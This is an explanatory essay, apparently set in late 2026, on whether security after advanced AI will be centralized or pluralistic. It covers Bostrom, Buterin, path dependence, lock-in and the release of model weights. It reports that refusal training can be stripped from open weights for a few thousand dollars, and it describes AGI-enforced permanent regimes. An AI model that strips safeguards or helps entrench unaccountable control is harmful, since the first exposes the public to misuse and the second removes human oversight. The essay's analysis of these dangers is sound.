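# Centralized or Pluralistic Security After Advanced AI: How Leading Developers and States May Settle the Choice by Default

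## What is the choice between centralized and pluralistic security?

Centralized and pluralistic security are two broad ways a civilization can protect itself from its own most dangerous technologies. Under centralized security, one authority, or a tightly bound coalition, controls the most dangerous capabilities and polices everyone else. Under pluralistic security, many independent actors hold powerful capabilities and rely on defence, deterrence and mutual checks. Whichever arrangement lasts is the civilization's security architecture, which determines who holds dangerous capabilities and who prevents their misuse.

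Security today is partly centralized and partly pluralistic. Governments police their own citizens, though imperfectly, and nobody reliably polices governments. A few states have nuclear weapons, while almost anyone can have a computer. Advanced AI strains this arrangement because it may speed up the invention of both weapons and protections, and because someone has to control any sufficiently capable AI system.

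Two writers set out opposing positions before today's AI systems existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that civilization might survive some inventions only with far stronger policing and world governance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin wanted people to steer technology towards protection instead. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain network designed to run without a central operator, and he distrusts plans that give a few people great power. The two men agree on more than one might expect, and much of their disagreement depends on a quantity that neither can measure.

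### The offence-defence balance

That quantity is the offence-defence balance: how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending against the attack.

Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 in the widely used OpenSSL encryption library, exposed web traffic worldwide. An attacker needed one working exploit and one unpatched server, whereas defenders had to update all of their servers. But a fix is easy to copy, and it blocks that particular attack on every machine that receives it. AI makes both attack and defense easier, since a model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the program's maintainers. Which side wins then depends on practical matters, such as how fast operators install updates and who pays the maintainers. Technology firms did pay for work on OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but Sarah Myers West, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, points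 out that such money came in moments of crisis and never became a stable source of support. Patching too quickly can also cause problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in his weekly newsletter *AI #195*, noted a rise in cyber incidents that November, many of which came with assurances that the cause was hurried patching or overload from AI, not an attack. In the longer run, defenders can aim for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, which Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, counts among the tools that make much better security possible.

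Engineered pathogens seem harder to defend against. Buterin observed in 2023 that a person could already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the product within five days. A released virus also doesn't reveal who released it, which weakens deterrence. Bostrom imagines a case in which five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could make an agent that kills billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would probably last only a few years under those conditions. If the same five people could make only one small nuclear bomb in that year, most cities would probably survive, because a bomb doesn't copy itself as a pathogen does.

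Nobody can make eight billion people immune overnight, so defenders have to put much of the protection in place before an outbreak, such as air filtration, sensors and vaccine production. This protection doesn't have to be perfect. If each patient infects three others, an outbreak grows quickly. If clean air halves that number to 1.5, the outbreak will shrink once people prevent a little over a third of the remaining infections by wearing masks or staying at home. Buterin bases a scenario for 2042 on this mechanism, with pocket air testers and 60 per cent of people following simple precautions. The scenario sketches what defence could achieve, but most buildings still lack most of the equipment.

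No one knows how the balance will settle at technological maturity, the hypothetical state in which people have invented nearly all important technologies. Bostrom describes it as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Today's balance is a poor guide to that one, which depends on weapons and countermeasures that do not yet exist. Single inventions have shifted the balance before. Missile submarines helped to steady the Cold War from the mid-1960s because neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's in a surprise attack, and an easy way of tracking them would have undone much of that stability. The balance can also differ between domains, so a civilization with flawless software could still die of a plague. Bostrom allows that some technologies may favour destruction even at maturity, but he does not show that any do. Even if the final balance favours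 protection, the transition may not be safe, because dangerous inventions may arrive decades before the protections against them.

### Bostrom's case for central control

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a hypothetical world in which a nuclear bomb required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would have failed because other physicists would have discovered the method themselves, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal in the world.

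The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes the example. It is the claim that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, and no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Human motives vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

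Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The threat of punishment does not stop them. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people a given black ball would require, and the worst black balls require only one.

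That leaves two remedies that Bostrom considers general. Preventive policing would let states intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Global governance would stop states from striking first, racing one another into danger, or neglecting to police their own territory. Bostrom illustrates the first with a deliberately Orwellian "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI software would scan the recordings, and human officers would review whatever it flagged. He calculates that the scheme would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues that waiting for proof of danger could be fatal, because such a system takes years to build and the gap between a discovery and its misuse might be hours or days.

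This argument depends on the hypothesis being true, which Bostrom regards as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also offers no verdict on whether mass surveillance and world governance would be good on balance. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. A system able to catch thousands of determined people without a miss must also never fall into the wrong hands. Bostrom proposes requiring several independent parties to consent before it operates, but leaves open how likely that is to work.

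### Buterin's case for distributed defence

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for defensive acceleration; the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. He says people should build technologies that shift the balance towards defence without giving more power to central authorities. Bostrom also wants protective inventions to arrive before dangerous ones, but he doubts that better timing can deal with a weapon that stays easier to build than to stop.

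Buterin adds the political claim that people can safely have more freedom where defence is easy. His favourite example is Switzerland, which mountains have helped to protect from invaders and which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons. The open Eurasian steppe offered no such protection, and he sees it as the opposite of a model of good government. Better defence also reduces the policing needed to keep people safe from modern threats. A society that can make vaccines faster has less need to compel anyone, and one with more secure computers has fewer hackers to hunt down.

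Buterin also argues that the centre is often the source of the danger. Replying to the freedom tag in 2025, he pointed to Covid. Governments had funded research that altered viruses and may have caused the pandemic, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease spread through the air. He expects something similar with AI. He thinks that militaries are the most likely source of a catastrophic system and that governments tend to exempt their militaries from safety rules.

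People may not want a monopolist. In all nine polls that Buterin ran in 2023, a majority said they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years for everyone than let a single company, government or international body monopolize it. These were small social-media polls, so they are weak evidence about the general public, but they suggest that the people he reached didn't much trust any of the candidates.

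The objection Buterin found most compelling is that air filters and proven-correct software take decades to spread, while his critics in AI safety expected superintelligence within about six years. He partly concedes the point. He would begin with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, add a switch to industrial AI hardware that would stop it from running unless three international bodies signed a weekly authorization. This shared, temporary form of central control would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin also doubts that many rival superintelligent systems would stay in balance by themselves, which implies that pluralism needs upkeep. Ethereum's community had to work deliberately to bring the share of its dominant software down from above 70 per cent to under 45, and an AI system that improves itself could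 pull ahead much faster.

### Two fears, and the ground between them

Those who favour central control most fear a catastrophe caused by one of many actors, a risk that grows with the number of actors. Suppose, for illustration, that each independent holder of a devastating weapon has a 1 per cent chance of using it over some period. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10 per cent for ten holders and 63 per cent for a hundred. If defences stop nine attacks in ten, the chance of a successful attack with a hundred holders falls to about 10 per cent. Good defence and few holders can therefore substitute for each other, and the offence-defence balance determines how many holders there can be at a given level of risk.

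Those who favour pluralism fear that whoever holds centralized control could become a tyrant. Centralizing control leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong, but one failure could last indefinitely. Past rulers could not watch everyone, and they depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Buterin worries that AI removes both limits, so that a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, could oppress a whole country. Bostrom also fears lasting tyranny, and writes that a world government ruled by a bad enough ideology could be "game over for political progress".

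Where attack is easy, Buterin expects either catastrophe or the rise of a self-appointed protector who never steps down. Distributing weapons without distributing defences could therefore lead to the tyranny that pluralists want to avoid.

Few real arrangements are fully centralized or fully pluralistic, and Buterin calls centralized control a spectrum. A few rival blocs might each keep tight control at home and deter the others abroad. The nearest precedent is the Cold War, which was dangerous. Bostrom notes that the superpowers' arsenals reached 70,000 warheads, and that John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Blocs can keep dangerous tools away from lone fanatics but still have an incentive to strike each other first. A society can also centralize control of a single domain. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored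 companies could synthesize DNA for everybody, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Whether a country should have one advanced AI project or several is a narrower form of the same question.

### Who holds the capabilities in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In November 2026, Mowshowitz described new models from three of them: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. The states that matter most are the United States, where these three companies are based, and China, whose developers are prominent among those that publish their models.

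Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It is physical and expensive, so it is easier to count and control than an idea or a file.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and users can access it only on the owner's terms.

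Late in 2026 the writer Scott Alexander defended a "plan C", in which safety-minded companies build the most powerful AI with as large a lead as they can get and use that lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is in practice the same as openly nationalist racing, since both rest on the belief that the good side must get there first. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, leans the other way. Writing as American agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, he warned that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did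 not have a large lead.

Companies also take sides. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta develops AI models, published a manifesto in August 2026 that disputes that "an extreme concentration of power" is the only safe path. Mike Masnick, whose response appears on Techdirt's *decentralization* page, agreed with the point but distrusted Zuckerberg. West is more critical of the idea that openness brings pluralism. She argues that as long as a few technology giants own the compute, open weights allow little more than minor changes.

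### De facto and deliberate choices

None of these people has the job of choosing a security architecture, and possibly nobody ever will. In a de facto choice, decisions that people made for other reasons add up to settle the outcome. Bostrom describes one way this could happen. Cameras get cheaper and monitoring proves convenient, until a society is one small step from total surveillance without having weighed it against any alternative. Such drift matters most where early steps shape later ones (path dependence) and where they sharply and lastingly narrow the likely outcomes (lock-in).

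A deliberate choice, as a working definition, has to pass three tests:

- The decision compares the alternatives. A government that builds a surveillance system in panic after an attack, without asking what better defences could have achieved, fails this test however openly it acts.
- An identifiable body with a claim to authority takes the decision. The claim is to legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, as distinct from the power to impose them. Bostrom remarks that, as far as his hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower could impose safety on everyone else. That would take power alone.
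- Someone can review the decision afterwards, with a real prospect of changing it.

The tests apply to how a decision comes about and favor neither architecture. An elected legislature could choose central control deliberately, and pluralism could arise because nobody managed to stop it. Plan C shows that a decision can pass one test and fail another. Its defenders do compare alternatives, but a company's directors have no evident authority over the rest of the world. If their company used its lead to halt rival development everywhere, as EconoTimes describes the plan, few people outside the company could reverse the decision.

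## How can early decisions settle the outcome without anyone choosing it?

Economists call a process like Bostrom's drift into surveillance path-dependent, because its result depends on early events that could easily have gone differently. They developed the theory in the 1980s, mostly by studying machines, and political scientists later extended it to laws and institutions.

The standard example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why nearly everyone still typed on a layout from the 1870s. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) recounts in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to make the type bars of his early machine jam less often, and that Remington built about a thousand of these typewriters in its sewing-machine factory. Later machines no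 longer jammed, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, schools taught it and offices bought it.

David identified three conditions that kept the layout in place, although no one ever compared keyboards on behalf of all future typists. A typist's training had to match her keyboard (technical interrelatedness). Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to offices, and each additional machine made the training more useful to typists (economies of scale). Retraining a typist cost far more than moving the letters on a machine, so manufacturers fitted the machines to the typists (quasi-irreversibility of investment).

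### Arthur's model in numbers

Arthur's model of this kind of process is simple enough to work through by hand. Its best-known version is in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two options, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter takes whichever option is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

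Suppose people choose between options A and B. Each person values their preferred option at 10 and the other at 7, and each option gains 0.1 in value for every earlier adopter. The first arrivals follow their tastes. But if B pulls ahead by 30, its extra adopters add 3 to its value, and someone who prefers A now finds the two equally good. If the lead grows beyond 30, she chooses B, and so does everyone after her, whatever their tastes. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the critical lead equals the gap in taste divided by the benefit from each adopter, here 3 / 0.1 = 30.

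Until someone crosses that threshold, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. If the lead is *d*, its square after the next arrival is either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)². The average of those two is *d*² + 1, so the expected square of the lead grows by exactly 1 with each arrival. The contest ends when the lead reaches 31 in either direction, where its square is 961, so it takes 961 arrivals on average. Half of all contests end within about 730 arrivals, but a few very long ones raise the average.

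Neither option is better here, and each starts with an even chance of winning. If A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (31 + *d*)/62. A lead of 10, which might arise just from the order in which people arrived, gives A odds of about two to one. An observer who knew everyone's tastes could predict that one option would take the whole market, but not which one.

A government that wants to influence the result should act early. If it pays each adopter of A a subsidy of 1 from the start, those who prefer B switch to A once A leads by 21, while those who prefer A switch to B only once B leads by 41. This raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 66 per cent. If the government waits until B leads by 100, the same subsidy changes no one's choice. It would then have to pay more than 7 per adopter to win back those who prefer A, and more than 13 to attract those who prefer B.

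The winner can also be the worse option. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and option A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while option B is worth 7 at first and gains 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After a hundred people have adopted A, it is worth 20 to the next person. If those hundred people had adopted B instead, B would be worth 27.

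All of this depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. Arthur notes that competing technologies can share a market if those benefits level off. In the first example, if the benefits stopped growing after twenty adopters, popularity could add at most 2 to an option's value, too little to overcome a preference worth 3.

### Where the model fits AI, and where it fails

The closest match in AI is how organizations get access to a capable model. A hospital or a government agency can use a closed model or run an open-weight one itself. Either way, it writes software around the model, trains its staff and gets its security officers to approve the arrangement. This work makes the same choice easier for the next organization, because suppliers improve their tools and auditors learn what to check. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, describes the same effect among railways, where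 a track gauge is more valuable to each railway when more of its neighbours use it.

None of these organizations means to decide who should hold dangerous capabilities, but their choices affect how easily a later government could impose central control. If nearly all of them rely on closed models, most of what that government needs will already be in place, whereas if thousands run their own copies, it would have to take those copies away from each of them.

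Arthur's model fits AI poorly in other respects, several of which he acknowledges. He assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that adopters cannot wait and do not care what later adopters will do. In AI, a few frontier developers and governments make many of the important decisions while watching one another. A developer can offer access below cost to build a lead, or publish its weights to keep a rival from building one. Arthur's adopters also choose only once, whereas AI users can combine both kinds of access or change their minds later.

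Some of these differences make lock-in less likely, since users who can switch easily are not committed to one option, but others make it more likely. In the 1989 article, Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. Agencies that expect open-weight models to fall behind will avoid them, which will give developers less reason to keep publishing them.

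AI therefore has no equivalent to the figure of 961 arrivals. With so few large actors, two or three decisions might settle the outcome, and those decisions would not be random.

### How a submarine reactor shaped civilian nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because there too a few large organizations made the early choices. The economist Robin Cowan studied the case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). In the early 1950s engineers were considering reactors that used ordinary ("light") water, heavy water, or gas and graphite. The United States Navy wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, the Navy chose light water and spent heavily on developing the design. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, put to sea in 1955.

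When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, light water was the design its engineers understood best. Rickover's organization oversaw the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began producing electricity in 1957. Westinghouse and General Electric had both built reactors for the Navy, and in the 1960s they sold light-water stations to utilities at attractive fixed prices. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had a lead in operating experience that they could not overcome. Cowan argues that light water came to dominate even though many considered it inferior for producing electricity.

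The Navy chose its reactor carefully, but for use in submarines. The choice of a civilian reactor was largely de facto, in the sense used in the previous section. A government that first adopts AI for defence or intelligence could shape civilian access in a similar way. It would choose suppliers and rules with secrecy and reliability in mind, and those suppliers and rules would be the most readily available when it turned to civilian use.

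A state with its own industry and enough determination could stay with its own reactor design, though it had to pay for the development itself. Canada kept its heavy-water design, and Britain went on building gas-cooled reactors for decades. France, however, gave up its gas-graphite design for light water around 1970. No rival design received as much investment as light water, so no one can be sure that light water was the worse choice.

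### Why politics makes reversal harder

The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to self-reinforcing processes than markets are. He uses the term "path dependence" only for cases where each step makes another in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path becomes harder.

He illustrates this with an urn that works differently from Bostrom's. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the share of one colour from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, a single draw moves the shares by less than one percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but at a different level each time someone repeats the experiment.

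Arthur listed four sources of such self-reinforcement: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, finds all four in institutions. A new regulator is expensive to create, its staff get better at the job, and the firms it oversees both hire people who know its rules and come to expect it to stay.

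Pierson adds that people who hold political authority can change the rules in ways that increase their own power, a source of self-reinforcement that markets mostly lack. A slight advantage may then grow until their opponents no longer think resisting is worthwhile, and to outsiders the absence of conflict looks like consent. For example, an agency that sees new AI models before anyone else would be well placed to write the rules about who sees the next ones.

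The usual ways of correcting mistakes are also weak. A badly run ministry rarely has a competitor to lose its work to, as a badly run shop does. Politicians also find it hard to learn from a policy's results, because many things affect those results at once. This is especially hard in security. After ten years without an AI-enabled attack, defenders of a strict regime would say that it had worked, and critics would say that nobody had been planning an attack.

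Politicians also tend to have short time horizons. In 1981, when an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of the American pension system, he declined to spend political capital on a problem that a successor would face in 2010. Changing course usually takes money and goodwill now, while the benefits arrive when somebody else is in office. In addition, lawmakers often deliberately make their arrangements hard to overturn, because they expect their opponents to win office one day. Some create agencies that even they can't control, so that their rivals won't be able to either.

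Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to the metric system, but notes that this was a fairly easy case because the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at the same time, and the change itself cost little. It would be harder to move thousands of organizations from one way of running AI to another against the wishes of those who profit from the current one.

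### Has anyone shown a harmful lock-in?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that the most famous case, the QWERTY keyboard, was a failure. They re-examined the evidence that typists would do better with a rival keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. Dvorak appeared to have been involved in the wartime Navy tests that favoured it, and a more careful government study in 1956 found no good case for retraining typists. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, went further, concluding that each keyboard in the wider QWERTY family was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs.

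In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis argued more broadly, in Pierson's summary, that path dependence matters only where a better course was available and someone could have recognized it at the time. This excludes early accidents that affect the outcome without making it worse, and those that lead to an outcome people regret only with hindsight. They expect the remaining cases to be rare, because a market rewards whoever spots the mistake first.

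In the example of the slow starter, an investor who foresees that B will be worth 27 could pay the first fifteen adopters to take it. The payments would start at 3 and fall by 0.2 each time, for a total of 24. B could then compete without help. If he held a patent on B, he could recover the money from later users.

Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit where firms are choosing technologies, but replies that nobody can patent an institution. Good rules for dangerous AI would protect people who had paid nothing towards them, so an investor could not recover the money. The argument also depends on patents and capital markets to make far-sighted investment possible, and people had to build those institutions first. Pierson adds that explaining why a society took a particular path requires knowing about the accidents along the way, even the unavoidable ones. David (1997), in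 *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, judged their classification of limited use for history and misleading for economic policy.

Liebowitz and Margolis weaken the claim that markets often get stuck with bad products, and the QWERTY keyboard now looks like a poor example of it. Their objection matters less for the choice of a security architecture, because a de facto choice doesn't have to be a bad one. Perhaps nobody compared the alternatives on everyone's behalf and the keyboard still turned out well.

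Liebowitz and Margolis's standard also gives odd results when the stakes are this high. A civilization that doesn't know the final offence-defence balance could drift into the wrong security architecture and be destroyed without making a mistake they would call avoidable.

### How long could a settled outcome last?

The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted about 150 years. Some writers think early decisions about advanced AI could have effects that last as long as civilization.

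Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. A feature of civilization becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. The world can still change after lock-in. If one country became dominant, its government might be transformed many times, but its rise could still have ruled out most of the futures in which another country led. The definition has no precise boundary, since people can disagree about how large the reduction in uncertainty has to be.

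The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He answers the objection that almost nothing in politics has lasted by arguing that past turbulence had particular causes, which technology may remove. Rulers died and couldn't choose what the next generation would believe, new inventions upset old regimes, and foreign powers conquered them.

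An AGI could keep enforcing a constitution as its founders intended, which no founder has managed to ensure. In MacAskill's account, a dominant power would first train the AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over the police and armed forces, which by then would be largely machines. The power would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident could destroy it. As the working versions learned and changed, officials could restart the original to check whether the newer versions were still faithful to the constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey.

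Other mechanisms work through people. A ruler who never aged, or who left behind a digital copy of his mind, would not need to trust an heir. Governments that designed new minds, human or artificial, to approve of them might hardly need to watch their citizens. At technological maturity, there would be no further inventions to upset the arrangement.

Two of MacAskill's mechanisms closely match the two security architectures. Centralized security could become permanent if power becomes concentrated worldwide, because the leading group would have no outside rival to remove it or prove it wrong. He thinks even a small lead in AI could grow into dominance, because progress would keep accelerating. Pluralistic security could become permanent through lasting defence-dominance, in which holding a position always takes far fewer resources than seizing it. No one could then conquer anyone else, and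 whoever held territory and resources when this began could keep them indefinitely.

Permanent protection would shield a tyrant's territory as well as a free community's, which complicates Buterin's case for making defence easy. MacAskill gives distant star systems as a possible example. If settlers can always defend them, the rule for dividing them up, even one as crude as first come, first served, could determine who holds power for as long as civilization survives.

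MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He estimates that the spread of possible values for the long-term future will narrow by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### From ten years to for ever

No government today could make itself permanent in one step, but MacAskill thinks one could do it in stages. If the leaders of a world government were very likely to stay in power for ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might therefore come long before the technology for permanent control exists, and he believes it may already be possible to pass it.

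The argument depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. The table gives the chance that such a government survives under three illustrative assumptions, each with a 10 per cent risk in the first ten years. If the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, three terms add up to 70 years and ten terms to 10,230.

| Risk of losing power | After 10 years | After 70 years | After 10,230 years | For ever |
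|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 90% | 48% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% in every term, however long | 90% | 73% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% in the first term, then half as much in each new term | 90% | 83% | 81% | 81% |

Even the second assumption is generous to the rulers, since their yearly risk has to fall by about half whenever the term doubles, and they still lose power eventually. To have any real chance of lasting forever, they need something like the third assumption, in which each term is safer than the last despite being twice as long, and wanting to stay in power is not enough to make it so.

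History looks more like the first two rows. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol of American voluntary associations, which found that large ones often stayed large for decades, though most eventually shrank. The study covered associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century.

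MacAskill's examples of ideological purges show mainly that rulers try to entrench themselves. The crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did wipe them out. But Mary I's campaign to make England Catholic again ended with her death, and Elizabeth I soon outlawed the Catholic Mass. Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia fell to a Vietnamese invasion after less than four years.

MacAskill would answer that advanced technology could prevent disruptions such as a ruler's death or a foreign invasion. This is a serious reply, but it depends on technology that nobody has built. The enforcing AI would have to remain loyal to a complicated constitution through many rounds of learning, and people would have to be able to check that it had. MacAskill relies on future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, to make such checks possible between rival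 states. A ruling coalition could also split within its first ten years. Holden Karnofsky finds lock-in plausible, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century* he conceded that his main case for it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it.

The same process could also help keep options open. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that people could use a short period of collective reflection to arrange a longer one. For example, a temporary agreement to prevent any group from seizing control might give its members time to negotiate a better one. The arithmetic in the table would also apply to the temporary agreement, and it would have to become more secure with each renewal.

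But rulers might not need many terms. MacAskill expects AGI to compress much invention into years or decades. If so, a government that was secure for only the first ten or twenty years might still be in office when the inventions that usually unseat governments had mostly stopped. Its prospects would then be much closer to those in the third row of the table than those in the first.

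## What does publishing model weights settle?

The permanent regimes MacAskill describes depend on technology that does not exist yet, but some AI developers already make an irreversible decision when they publish model weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

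The developer uploads the weights, which are very large files, with a licence that sets out what users may do. Other people download the files and pass copies on, and cloud companies load them onto their own servers and sell access. Some users train the model further, rename it and build it into a product. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare. Other developers are less open about which model they started from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House select committee on China, warned that a derivative can carry the original's training without its origin being disclosed. Nobody has a list of the products that contain a given model, so it is harder to trace than a radio on a mobile-phone mast, which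 inspectors can find.

Most of a developer's safeguards no longer work once it publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban users and improve its protections when they fail. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these measures require control over access. The main protection in the published files is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove it with further training. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

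The developer also loses the power to recall the model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two most capable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), published the weights of GLM-5.2. An order to Z.ai could have closed its download page but would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

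A published model can become more capable after release. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore already had much of what they needed to build a stronger model, though not Z.ai's data or methods. A safety test on the day of release can miss capabilities that other people later develop from the same weights.

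### One developer can decide for everyone

If five developers can each publish a dangerous model and four decide against it, the fifth decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this can go wrong even when everyone wants what is best for the world. Each developer estimates the value of publishing with some error. If publishing would do harm, the developer that most underestimates the harm is the most likely to publish.

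Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of releasing the model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula that applies to independent holders of a devastating weapon. With *p* at 10 per cent, that is 41 per cent for five developers, 65 per cent for ten and 88 per cent for twenty. The risk rises as more developers learn to build the model, even if none of them becomes more reckless.

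The five developers' judgments are unlikely to be fully independent, because they read the same research, run similar tests and may answer to the same government. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would stay at 10 per cent however many developers there were. For an intermediate case, suppose the danger is obvious four times out of five, and nobody publishes. The fifth time it is subtle, and each developer has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing it and publishing. Each developer still publishes 10 per cent of the time on average, but the chance that at least one does is about 19 per cent, lower than if their judgments were fully independent.

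Correlation can also come from rivalry. A developer that expects a competitor to publish a similar model anyway may decide that its own release adds little risk. If all developers reason this way, *p* itself rises, and none of them could have changed the outcome by holding back alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. In their simple example, the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but with two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, for one above 1. The agents could also pool their evidence and decide together, although in some cases sharing the evidence is itself dangerous.

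The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If several bodies must all approve a release, the most pessimistic of them decides, and a useful model may never come out. The argument also assumes that the act is harmful. If it is beneficial, it helps to have many people who could do it. The historical record is mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, its staff thought that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too early to judge whether the staff were wrong. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their admission that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle.

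Many in the industry think publishing is beneficial. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) hosts on its website argues that open models let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, whereas a few closed models create "single points of failure". If that is right, the curse matters much less. The curse makes release more likely when there are many potential publishers, but whether that is dangerous depends on the model.

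### How far do open models trail closed ones?

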